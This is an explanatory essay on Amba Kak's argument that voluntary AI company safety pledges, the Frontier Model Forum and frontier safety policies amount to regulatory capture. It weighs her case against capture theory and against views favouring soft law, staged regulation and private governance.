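# Amba Kak's argument that industry AI safety frameworks amount to regulatory capture

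## The 2023 pledges, company safety policies and the meaning of regulatory capture

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House about the safety, security and trustworthiness of their artificial intelligence (AI) products. There was no penalty for breaking them. Amba Kak, a lawyer and co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, argues that companies that write their own safety commitments also decide what oversight will cover. She argues that this can be corrected only by legally binding rules that are set in public and that a public authority or a court can enforce with penalties. Her argument belongs to a much older debate over regulatory capture, the steering of regulation towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's.

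### Eight promises about future models

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments under three headings.

| Heading | What the companies promised |
|---|---|
| Safety | 1. Test models, internally and with outside experts, for misuse, societal risks and national security dangers |
| Safety | 2. Share information about risks with one another and with governments |
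| Security | 3. Protect the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers that make a model work) |
| Security | 4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws |
| Trust | 5. Help users tell whether AI produced a piece of audio or visual content |
| Trust | 6. Publish reports on what models can do, where they fail and what they suit |
| Trust | 7. Give priority to research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy |
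| Trust | 8. Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change |

The 2023 pledges were most detailed on testing. The companies promised to examine whether a model could help someone build a biological, chemical or radiological weapon, break into computer systems, control physical equipment or copy itself, and to test for bias and discrimination. Other pledges were less demanding, because companies already have a strong commercial reason to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and a promise to build more advanced AI for good causes is hard to distinguish from their ordinary business.

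Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as the frontier models that new ones had to surpass. The promises on testing, watermarking and public reports therefore did not cover the systems the public was using in July 2023, or any later model weaker than GPT-4.

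Nobody took responsibility for checking whether the companies kept their pledges. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, found no terms on enforcement or compliance, and O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, reported that the companies had agreed to some outside oversight without detailing who would audit them. The one legal route to enforcement was through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the agency has treated broken public promises as such practices. Enforcement would depend heavily on the wording, since the agency would struggle to prove that a company had broken a pledge to "commit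 generally to empowering trust and safety teams."

The Biden administration presented the pledges as a precursor to law, not a replacement for it. The White House called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies said they intended to keep them in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. In September 2023 eight more companies signed: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes the commitments as a "bridge to government action". But there was no deadline for that action, and if Congress passed nothing, the pledges would continue to serve in place of a law.

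### The Frontier Model Forum

In their commitment on sharing information, the companies had promised to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing common safety standards. Five days after the White House event, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced one. Their joint statement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, gave the body four aims: to advance safety research, identify best practices, share knowledge with policymakers, academics and civil society, and support useful applications of AI. The examples it gave of such applications were copied word for word from the eighth commitment in the White House text.

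The Forum is legally a trade body, a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code. It states in *Our mission* that it is funded by fees from member firms, that an operating board of members' representatives oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole, and that it does not lobby. That account does not mention the advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" that the founders had also promised. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts operating revenue at $3 million for the 2025 financial year, up from $2 million, and lists six board members, one each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four of the six work in policy or public affairs at their companies. Amazon and Meta had joined in May 2024. Inflection, which signed the July 2023 pledges, is not on the list.

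The Forum's requirements for these firms are mostly conditions for joining. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, an applicant must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale. A frontier model is ordinarily one at or beyond the most capable level of its time, but the Forum deliberately uses a broader definition for membership, which includes any general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The applicant must publicly acknowledge the risks, publish guidelines for evaluating them, and support outside research. It must also have safety reviews that "may lead to the delay or suspension" of a release, but it need not show that a review has ever done so. Members agree to fund the Forum's safety work for at least three years. The published criteria include no penalty for a firm that later fails to meet them, and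 they don't give the Forum power to inspect a model or stop its release.

The Forum has still produced work that a regulator might want. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and it now manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund that companies and philanthropists set up in late 2023. It has also published guidance on how companies should write their safety policies, and the firms that would have to follow this guidance pay for it.

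Three of the founders now want a body with a more formal role. The Information, in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, reported in September 2026 that the three companies planned their own standards organisation, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by early 2027. This would be an ambitious form of self-regulation, in which an industry writes its own rules and checks its own compliance. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the body would reportedly write rules on pre-release testing and safety incident reporting, and would certify outside auditors, but that its enforcement powers were still undefined. The companies modelled it on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms, although FINRA answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI companies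 had at first wanted federal oversight too, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, so it is not quite accurate to say that they were simply avoiding supervision.

### How a frontier safety policy works

The Forum and the White House pledges operate across the industry. Within a company, the main instrument is the frontier safety policy, which states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The closest thing to a common template is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The full text is in AGORA's archive copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

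Suppose a company following this template is about to release a model that is highly capable in biology. The company's policy must set a threshold, the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless something reduces it. In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum published a brief on a core threshold for biology, on which it saw an industry consensus emerging. The company then needs a test, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed with support from the AI Safety Fund. Its 322 questions, which include original micrographs and photographs, measure how well a model can give practical troubleshooting advice to someone doing laboratory work on viruses.

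A high score would give the company reason to think the model was near or past the threshold. The company would then add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or tightening security around its weights, and estimate the remaining risk. If that estimate fell below the threshold, the company could release the model. If no safeguard could bring the risk below the threshold, the company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

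Each company makes these judgements itself. Under the AGORA text, signatories should set their thresholds "with input from trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". They go ahead only if "they assess" that the remaining risk is low enough. They may change their approach later if they publish their reasons. They must explain how outsiders take part in assessing the risks, "if at all", and may withhold sensitive commercial information where the harm of disclosure would outweigh the benefit to society. The pledge not to deploy is strong on paper, but its force depends on where a company sets its thresholds and how candidly it interprets its own test results.

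The 2024 AI Seoul Summit extended this model well beyond the original group. All seven of the July 2023 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, as did Cohere and IBM from the September round. New signatories included Mistral AI of France, Samsung Electronics of South Korea and Zhipu of China. UK ministers announced in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that leading developers without a safety framework would publish one before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. More companies had joined by 7 February that year, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

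The Seoul signatories also restated the eight White House commitments almost word for word, but one change bears directly on Kak's argument. In 2023 the companies had promised to test for bias and discrimination as well as weapons and hacking risks, but in 2024 they promised to test for "severe and novel threats" and to write safety frameworks "focused on severe risks". They kept the promise to prioritize research on societal risks, but the words "bias", "discrimination" and "privacy" appear nowhere in the Seoul text. It is unclear who wanted them removed. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments, so the narrowing alone is weak evidence of industry pressure. It does show that much can be removed from a list of promises without a public vote.

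### Capture of an agency and capture of the agenda

Accounts of the theory of regulatory capture usually start with *The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 article in which the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Firms want the use of the state's power to coerce, which no firm has. They may seek subsidies, limits on new competitors, measures against rival products, or fixed prices. Stigler thought firms would usually prefer limits on competitors to cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who claim a share of it. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

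Stigler argues that voters put up with this because each of them loses only a little and has little reason to study the matter, while the firms have much at stake and can offer politicians money and jobs. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, and that political scientists had described industry control of agencies well before him. They also think he overstated his case. Within about a decade of the article, the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking, which is hard to explain with a theory in which industries keep their protection. Some of his evidence also had another possible explanation. Stigler found that states with longer railroad hauls allowed heavier trucks, and inferred that railroads sought strict limits only where trucks competed with them.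 But thinly populated states would tend to have long hauls anyway, and could more safely allow heavy trucks.

Later scholars have asked for more proof. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reserve the term for cases in which an industry, by its own "intent and action", repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone alleging capture should therefore define the public interest in a way that evidence or argument could refute, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry sought this shift and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. It is not enough to show that the industry benefited from a rule. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. It is weak if the public still gains from the regulation, though less than it should, and strong if the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a wholly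 new policy and agency.

Most of this literature concerns existing agencies, but the July 2023 pledges involved no regulator that anyone could capture. In a 2006 review, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes, the economist Ernesto Dal Bó distinguished a narrow sense of capture, in which regulated firms manipulate the agencies that are supposed to control them, from a broad sense, in which special interests affect "state intervention in any of its forms". The broad sense can include influence over whether the state intervenes at all. A company can exert influence at this early stage through what *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) calls agenda-setting power, the power to set the agenda that another actor must follow. Whoever first lists the risks or defines which models count may set the terms from which legislators later start.

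In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the Commission satisfied the "popular clamor" for supervision, though its supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it could shield the railroads from harsher laws. Critics of voluntary pledges fear much the same effect, even without a commission. Carpenter and Moss caution that the letter records only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected, and the same caution applies to AI. Capture of the agenda is also harder to demonstrate than capture of an agency, because there is no earlier rule to measure a shift against, only a law that legislators might otherwise have written.

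According to the AI Now Institute's profile, *Amba Kak*, Kak advised India's telecommunications regulator on net neutrality, worked on global policy at Mozilla, and was senior adviser on AI at the FTC until 2022. The FTC is the agency best placed to pursue a company for breaking its 2023 pledges. Kak co-leads AI Now, which studies concentrated power in the AI industry. She has testified to Congress several times, including at House hearings on data and AI in October 2023 (*AI Now's Testimony on Data Minimization*, 2023) and on AI regulation in May 2025 (Hendrix, *US House Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership"*, 2025).

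## Kak's case, from voluntary pledges to weak laws

Kak has made parts of the argument in press comments, speeches and testimony to Congress, often with Sarah Myers West, her co-leader at AI Now. In chronological order, the parts form a six-step argument.

1. Private talks produce promises that companies can live with. In July 2023, in comments that the AI Now Institute reproduces, Kak said the White House list covered problems "comfortable to business as usual". Wider public debate would raise issues that companies would almost certainly refuse to take on voluntarily, because their business models might suffer.
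2. Research is no substitute for accountability. The companies had promised to study privacy and bias. Kak replied that plenty of research on both already existed.
3. The idea that AI needs a whole new body of law helps the largest companies. Kak (2023), in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee in October that starting from scratch causes delay and gives existing firms "significant influence on the scope and direction" of policy.
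4. A voluntary promise lasts only while it suits the company. In November 2023, at the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, companies agreed to testing before release. Kak (2023), in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, called this consensus "fragile" and asked why developers would change a product in ways that hurt their profit margins.
5. Consultation can use up the time for legislation. In May 2024 Kak and West said that the US Senate's nine "insight forums" on AI had "functioned as a stalling tactic".
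6. A weak law can do as much harm as no law if it prevents a stronger one. Brennan, Kak and West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, made this argument in June 2025 about a possible federal AI law.

Kak concludes that lawmakers who answer to the public should set the rules, with penalties behind them.

### Existing law and the Bletchley summit

In July 2023, Kak complained that the pledges left out competition and the discriminatory effects of AI. She was right about competition, but the companies had promised to test new models for bias and discrimination and to research those harms. They had not said what they would do if a test found discrimination, so her demand for accountability is stronger on that point. Her complaint about missing subjects fits the narrower Seoul commitments of 2024 better.

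In her October 2023 testimony, given for herself and West, Kak explains what she would have used in place of new frameworks. Italy's privacy regulator had banned ChatGPT that spring under general data protection law. It lifted the ban about a month later, after OpenAI gave users more information and let them keep their conversations out of training. An Illinois law requiring consent to collect face data led to a settlement with Clearview AI, which claimed to hold more than 10 billion faceprints. The settlement permanently bars Clearview from offering its database to most businesses, although Kak concedes in a footnote that it does not limit police use outside Illinois. In both cases an enforceable law changed what a company did, which no voluntary pledge had done. But both cases concern personal data, and privacy law offers much less protection against the dangers that frontier safety policies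 are meant to address, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

According to an excerpt on the AI Now Institute's website, Kak was one of three civil society representatives at the summit table at Bletchley and praised the commitments on testing before release. In her own remarks, she called the momentum towards independent testing "great", then asked what would make it effective. Evaluators would need enough money and the right incentives to stay independent, as well as access to the systems and legal protection. The harms they found would need "real enforceable consequences", and companies should not release a system widely until they had shown that they had dealt with its risks. Kak also asked what would happen to the AI systems already in public use, which the July 2023 pledges had largely left out. She accepts the testing at the centre of company safety frameworks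 but objects to leaving companies free to ignore the results.

### From pledges to federal law

By 2024 Kak's criticism had shifted from the pledges to lawmaking. When the Senate's forums ended in a roadmap of proposals, Kak and West objected that a "closed door industry-dominated process" had absorbed the momentum for regulation. They also feared that the roadmap's proposed $32 billion of public money for AI research would strengthen the companies that own AI infrastructure. They wrote that the forums "functioned as" a stalling tactic, which describes the forums' effect, and they named no company or senator who had planned the delay.

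A year later, the threat was preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. House Republicans had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, and Kak testified against it before a House subcommittee on 21 May 2025. She said that about half of the bills proposed in the states dealt with deepfakes, and that others required companies to tell people when AI affected their health care, education or employment (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership*, 2026). She wanted Congress to treat such measures as "the floor, not the ceiling".

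Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had chaired the House task force on AI, denied that the moratorium was a gift to the largest companies. He said those companies could cope with a thousand different state laws, while "two innovators in a garage" could not. Kak has disputed in the press that the patchwork of state laws is so daunting. She also said at the hearing that smaller AI firms already depend on the largest ones for computing resources and access to customers, so a moratorium would not end that dependence.

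Three weeks later, Kak, West and Kate Brennan, then AI Now's associate director, considered what might replace the moratorium. They feared an "industry-scripted federal standard" that would make companies disclose some basic information but stop states from requiring more.

Brennan and colleagues offered two precedents. In 2019, as campaigners called for bans on facial recognition in areas such as policing, several technology companies switched from resisting regulation to saying they supported it. Washington State eventually passed a facial recognition law with Microsoft's backing. Brennan and colleagues say it offered optional audits and stakeholder engagement, when many advocates had wanted a ban on police use. The second precedent is SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential",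 but they write that fifteen months later he was lobbying against a minor safety provision in the bill.

The Washington case fits their argument better, because Microsoft backed a weak law there and it passed. It remains unclear whether legislators would have banned police use if Microsoft had stayed out. The history of SB 1047 suggests that a company may support regulation in general but oppose a particular bill. OpenAI was also one of many opponents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the May 2025 hearing that many congressional Democrats had urged California's governor to reject what Thierer called "a major AI regulatory effort", and that the governor vetoed it.

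Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had opposed the moratorium in the *New York Times* and called for regulation centred on transparency. Brennan and colleagues agreed that the law should make companies disclose more. They wanted the disclosures to cover the whole AI supply chain and be meaningful to the public, especially in schools, workplaces and hospitals. But they thought disclosure was "far from enough", and that a federal law built around it could undermine the states' efforts to stop particular practices.

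Their subtitle, "Weak Regulation is as Bad as None", is too strong as a general rule. A federal disclosure law would give the public information it lacks if it left the states free to act. If it also cancelled stricter state laws, it could leave the public worse off than having no federal law, which is what Carpenter and Moss mean by strong capture. The case against a weak federal law therefore depends mostly on whether it overrides state laws, and much less on who drafted it.

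In April 2026, Kak discussed chief executives' motives in remarks about OpenAI that the AI Now Institute reproduces. She said the public had become so sceptical of AI that companies could no longer oppose every rule. Their next best move was "to place yourself in the driver's seat", and "every single one of them" was doing it. In August, Meta agreed to pay at least $12 billion to settle state prosecutors' accusations that it had deliberately designed addictive products that it knew harmed children. In the Democracy Now! interview *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026), Kak said that fines and litigation come too late, and that the era of looking to technology executives for answers to social and political questions was over.

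### What Kak's rules would require of a company

The June 2025 article lists four kinds of rule: limits on data collection, testing before release, bright-line rules against the worst abuses, and antitrust enforcement. In testimony to the Senate in July 2024 and to the House in May 2025, Kak explained how they would work.

A data minimization rule limits what personal data a company may collect, what it may use the data for and how long it may keep it. Kak's example was Recall, a Microsoft feature that continuously takes screenshots of a user's activity on a computer. Kak told senators that under such a rule, Microsoft would have had to assess before release whether the feature's usefulness outweighed the "honey pot" it created for attackers, and to document its answer. Lawmakers and the public could then have challenged that answer. Kak thought the rule would probably have discouraged Microsoft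 from developing the feature, which is plausible but can't be checked.

The user's consent would not release a company from these limits. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Kak argues that people cannot foresee what may happen to their data, and that companies therefore use consent as a catch-all defence. She also proposes limiting the purposes for which a company may use data, so that it could not keep combining data it had collected for separate services. The FTC had set a precedent for this when it penalised Amazon for storing children's voice recordings and rejected the company's explanation that it would use them to improve its Alexa algorithm.

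AI systems would have to undergo impact assessments before release. Independent evaluators (researchers, civil society groups or federal agencies) would carry out the assessments and continue them while the system was in use. They would have to look beyond narrow technical measures and laboratory conditions. A company that failed to address the harms they found would face strict penalties, and it would have to abandon any system whose design made those harms inevitable.

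Under a frontier safety policy, by contrast, the company judges its own test results. But in her Senate testimony, Kak doesn't specify how much remaining risk should block a release, which is what a company's own threshold is supposed to define. She also warned senators of a significant risk that compulsory audits become "a superficial checkbox exercise" that does more to shift liability than to protect anyone.

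A bright-line rule is a flat ban or requirement, so nobody has to weigh risks against benefits case by case. A good test result would not exempt a banned product. Kak's examples were targeted advertising to children and "emotion recognition" systems, which are supposed to detect people's inner states but which she says lack scientific validity. At the 2025 hearing, she wanted such rules for the "worst bad apples", along with broader regulation of business models based on getting users' attention whatever the consequences.

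Kak argues for acting before release because some harms cannot be undone. She told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce about a 14-year-old who died by suicide after using a Character.AI chatbot, and about automated systems in Michigan that falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment insurance fraud. Thierer argued at the same hearing that consumer protection and civil rights law already cover harms from AI. Kak had said in 2023 that the United States already had many of the tools it needed, but she and Thierer disagree about whether those tools are enough. Without the state laws, Kak said, people would have to rely on slow, costly and complicated lawsuits after the damage was done.

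Antitrust enforcement would limit how dominant companies can use their position. Kak argued that a few firms control both the computing resources that AI developers need and the routes to consumers, and so "play kingmaker" for everyone else. Regulators could stop a cloud company from using its dominance to restrict competition in AI, or a large platform from favouring its own AI products. The voluntary commitments contain no such limits. Antitrust enforcement is also relevant to regulatory capture, because Kak said at Bletchley that concentrated economic power gives a handful of companies outsized influence over political institutions.

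Binding rules can also go unenforced. The FTC, the most likely enforcer of all these rules, was under political pressure in 2025. Brennan and colleagues noted that the Trump administration had fired two of its Democratic commissioners and questioned the independence of enforcement agencies.

### Kak, AI Now and allied critics

Speaking about the Bletchley summit, Kak said there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation", according to the AI Now Institute. She warned that if companies set the tone, the regulation that followed would further entrench their interests. She was alleging capture in the broad sense, meaning industry control of the agenda.

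Allied critics use the term "regulatory capture" itself. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru applied it to technology leaders who warn of superintelligent AI while lobbying for self-regulation. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), describes AI companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

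Kak does not appear to have commented on the Frontier Model Forum or on any named company's frontier safety policy. Her closest remarks come from a speech at the United Nations in September 2025, where she said that AI firms have every incentive to "overclaim benefits and underplay risks", and that nobody should rely on companies that grade their own homework or, worse, set "the metrics by which we assess them" (Kak, 2025). She was speaking about the industry in general, but her objection extends naturally to frontier safety policies, because a company's threshold for dangerous capabilities is one such metric.

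Some of the sharper criticism comes from her colleagues. West said in 2023, in comments that the AI Now Institute reproduces, that self-regulation does not work. She also pointed out that OpenAI tended to call for regulation only of artificial general intelligence or of models above some threshold, which excluded everything it was already selling. The joint Bletchley civil society statement, the AI Now Institute's *As leaders look to international dialogues, civil society summit attendees urge prioritizing*, called for enforceable mandates in place of voluntary measures, new powers for regulators to impose sanctions, and an end to companies being able to "assign and mark their own homework". AI Now signed as an organisation, alongside the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Center for Democracy & Technology and others. Another colleague, Alli Finn, used the homework comparison in October 2026 about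 a proposed climate pledge on AI, according to the AI Now Institute's *Press* page.

### From authorship to capture

Companies can write a rule without harming the public, and they know things about their systems that a regulator does not. *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats industry participation as an important part of policymaking that can also cause capture. To argue from authorship to capture, Kak must also show that the companies' interests differ from the public's on the points they influenced, and that their influence moved the outcome away from what the public would otherwise have got.

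Kak supplies the first premise. She argues that AI is very expensive to build and that companies have no clear path to profit, so they feel pressure to release products early and play down the risks. This premise is most convincing on the subjects that the companies left off their lists, such as data collection and market power. A company has little reason to volunteer for limits on these, whereas it has its own reasons to avoid helping someone make a biological weapon.

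The second premise is harder to support. Kak describes a mechanism in which new frameworks cause delay and give companies influence, and the June 2025 article adds the two precedents. She does not show in either place what lawmakers would have done without the industry's involvement.

The history of federal privacy law comes closest to supplying that comparison. In October 2023 Kak urged the House to pass the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which contained the data minimization rules she wanted and had won strong support in committee. Congress did not pass it, and a later bipartisan privacy bill also failed. At the May 2025 hearing Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, said that Republican leaders had killed the later bill as soon as large technology companies lobbied against it. Obernolte blamed the states, which he said were defending their own privacy laws against a federal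 standard. Both were speaking amid a partisan dispute, and both causes may have played a part. If Trahan is right, the industry pushed policy away from a public draft, which is the kind of evidence Carpenter and Moss ask for. But because it concerns privacy law, it would bear only indirectly on company safety frameworks.

The argument also risks becoming unfalsifiable if a company's opposition to a bill counts as resisting oversight and its support counts as trying to control that oversight. Brennan and colleagues partly avoid this by looking at what a law contains, such as whether its audits are optional and whether states may go further. By that standard, a company's support for a law with compulsory outside testing, real penalties and no preemption could be evidence against Kak's argument.

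## Three opposing views of company safety frameworks

Some of Kak's opponents support soft law, meaning rules without legal force, because they think voluntary terms suit AI better than statutes do. Others want statutes eventually, and see company frameworks as a way to work out what the law should require. Free-market critics direct the charge of regulatory capture at strict safety rules instead, arguing that these help the largest companies because smaller rivals cannot afford to follow them.

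### Rules that companies can rewrite quickly

Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation welcomed the 2023 pledges in a statement that its parent think tank, ITIF, published that July. They argued that AI was developing quickly and that governments and companies could create and refine soft law "much faster than hard law proposals". They also argued that working with the experts who build frontier models would let policymakers oversee those models without hindering innovation. They expected the administration to keep adjusting the commitments as the risks changed, and they wanted the European Union to follow the American example and avoid "heavy-handed regulations" such as its proposed AI Act.

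The voluntary terms have changed to include outside auditing, without any act of Congress. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new accord with President Trump at the White House. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company is to set up "robust internal controls", work with an independent external auditor who assesses whether the controls work, and have a committee of its board evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signatories acknowledged in its text that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Juan Londoño (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute described the accord as a path towards a self-regulation standard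 and "in many ways a positive step", but one that left other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

But companies can drop promises as quickly as they add them. For example, they dropped their promise to test for bias in the ten months between the White House pledges and the Seoul commitments.

Kak's answer on record to the argument from speed is the Italian case in her October 2023 testimony. Passing a statute is slow, but applying one can be quick. For example, the Italian regulator got changes from OpenAI in about a month. Regulators would find it harder to require a test for biological dangers this way, because no existing privacy law calls for one and the test's details would soon go out of date. A legislature could address this by requiring testing in a statute and letting an agency update the test.

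Kak's reply to the 2026 accord has to be inferred from her stated principles, which imply that an outside auditor is of limited use if the company decides which controls to have. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, makes nearly the same objection in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), arguing that the accord leaves companies free to define "the scope and scale of their own oversight".

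### Frameworks as a step towards law

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, call industry self-regulation "an important first step" but think it unlikely to provide enough protection without government intervention. They argue that frontier models need their own rules because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and a model's capabilities can spread quickly to people who ignore its safeguards.

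Their route from company practice to law has three parts:

- Companies, government and others agree on safety standards, through a process that can revise them quickly.
- Developers register and report what they are building, so that regulators can see it. Whistleblower protections would support this.
- A public authority identifies and punishes violations, or developers need a licence to deploy a frontier model and perhaps even to develop one.

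Anderljung and colleagues propose starting with standards that closely resemble a frontier safety policy, with scrutiny by outside experts and a fresh assessment when new information arrives. A company that already follows such standards can show legislators which tests work and what they cost. Anderljung and colleagues admit that their definition of a frontier model is not precise enough for a regulation, a gap that practical experience might fill.

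The 2023 pledges gave legislators little of that experience. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Ee and O'Brien noted that the companies had not explained how test results would affect a decision to release a model, or how they would decide whether to let anyone download its weights. They wrote that it remained to be seen whether the pledges would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". Researchers at the Center for a New American Security had similar reservations in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Paul Scharre called the pledges a valuable first step that "must lead towards future binding regulations", and Tim Fist wanted companies to have a way to prove they had kept them.

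Anthropic has since made the fullest case for this view from inside the industry. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, its chief executive, Amodei, explained why the company had at first asked only for transparency. In 2023 and 2024, he argued, it was unclear what the most serious risks would look like or how best to test for them, so an early law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore wanted companies to disclose their safety procedures and test results, which legislators could use to write narrower rules later. Amodei now thought it was time for those rules. He proposed compulsory testing by qualified third parties for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, much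 as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft.

In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of frontier development. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), under this plan a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could have authority to block training as well as releases.

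Amodei also defends what companies do before any law exists. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and its rivals copy it so as not to lose staff, customers or good publicity. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company, and the process can only work for practices that recruits or customers care about. The history of embedded evaluators fits his description fairly well, though. Anthropic committed in September to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, the White House accord then advocated similar steps for the industry, and by November Amodei wanted the practice in legislation.

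Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a waiting period of 14 days, far below the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants for everyone. A company might reasonably refuse to wait three months while its competitors carry on, which is a good argument for a law and also supports Kak's claim that voluntary safety measures tend to stop where they become expensive. Amodei seems to accept much of this. VandeHei and Allen quote him as writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports his warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves.

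Kak and her colleagues had already rejected the transparency stage of this strategy in June 2025, when they argued against a federal law built around disclosure. Her later remark about companies taking the driver's seat also applies to a chief executive who drafts principles for Congress. Her likely response to the November plan is again an inference. Mandatory outside tests and a government power to stop a release come close to what she has asked for. But the four risks in Amodei's June proposal do not include discrimination, privacy or market power, and she has objected since 2023 to companies choosing the list of risks.

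The media scholar Dave Karpf raised the question of motive more directly in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company may sincerely fear the technology and still benefit if everyone slows down together.

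### Strict rules as protection for large companies

The R Street Institute bases its case on the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited because the bans removed their legal competitors. In AI, the Institute casts safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. The advocates may be sincere, but their warnings give politicians a respectable reason to pass rules whose costs hurt small firms most. Large companies can help write the details of those rules because legislators depend on their expertise, while companies that don't exist yet have no lobbyists.

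R Street also explains why AI companies would want such protection now. Leadership at the frontier has passed among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80 per cent since 2023. A company that can't rely on staying ahead has a motive to make entry more expensive. The motive is plausible, but R Street names no AI law that a large developer has obtained this way, so by the standard of Carpenter and Moss its charge is at least as incomplete as Kak's.

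The Institute's preferred alternative is private governance, in which competing standards bodies, auditors and insurers set the rules and lose business if their assurances prove worthless. It mentions credit-rating agencies as a model, which is an awkward choice because the agencies gave high ratings, paid for by the issuers, to many of the mortgage securities that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. Competition also disciplines providers mainly through their customers, and most victims of a biological weapon would not be customers of anyone involved.

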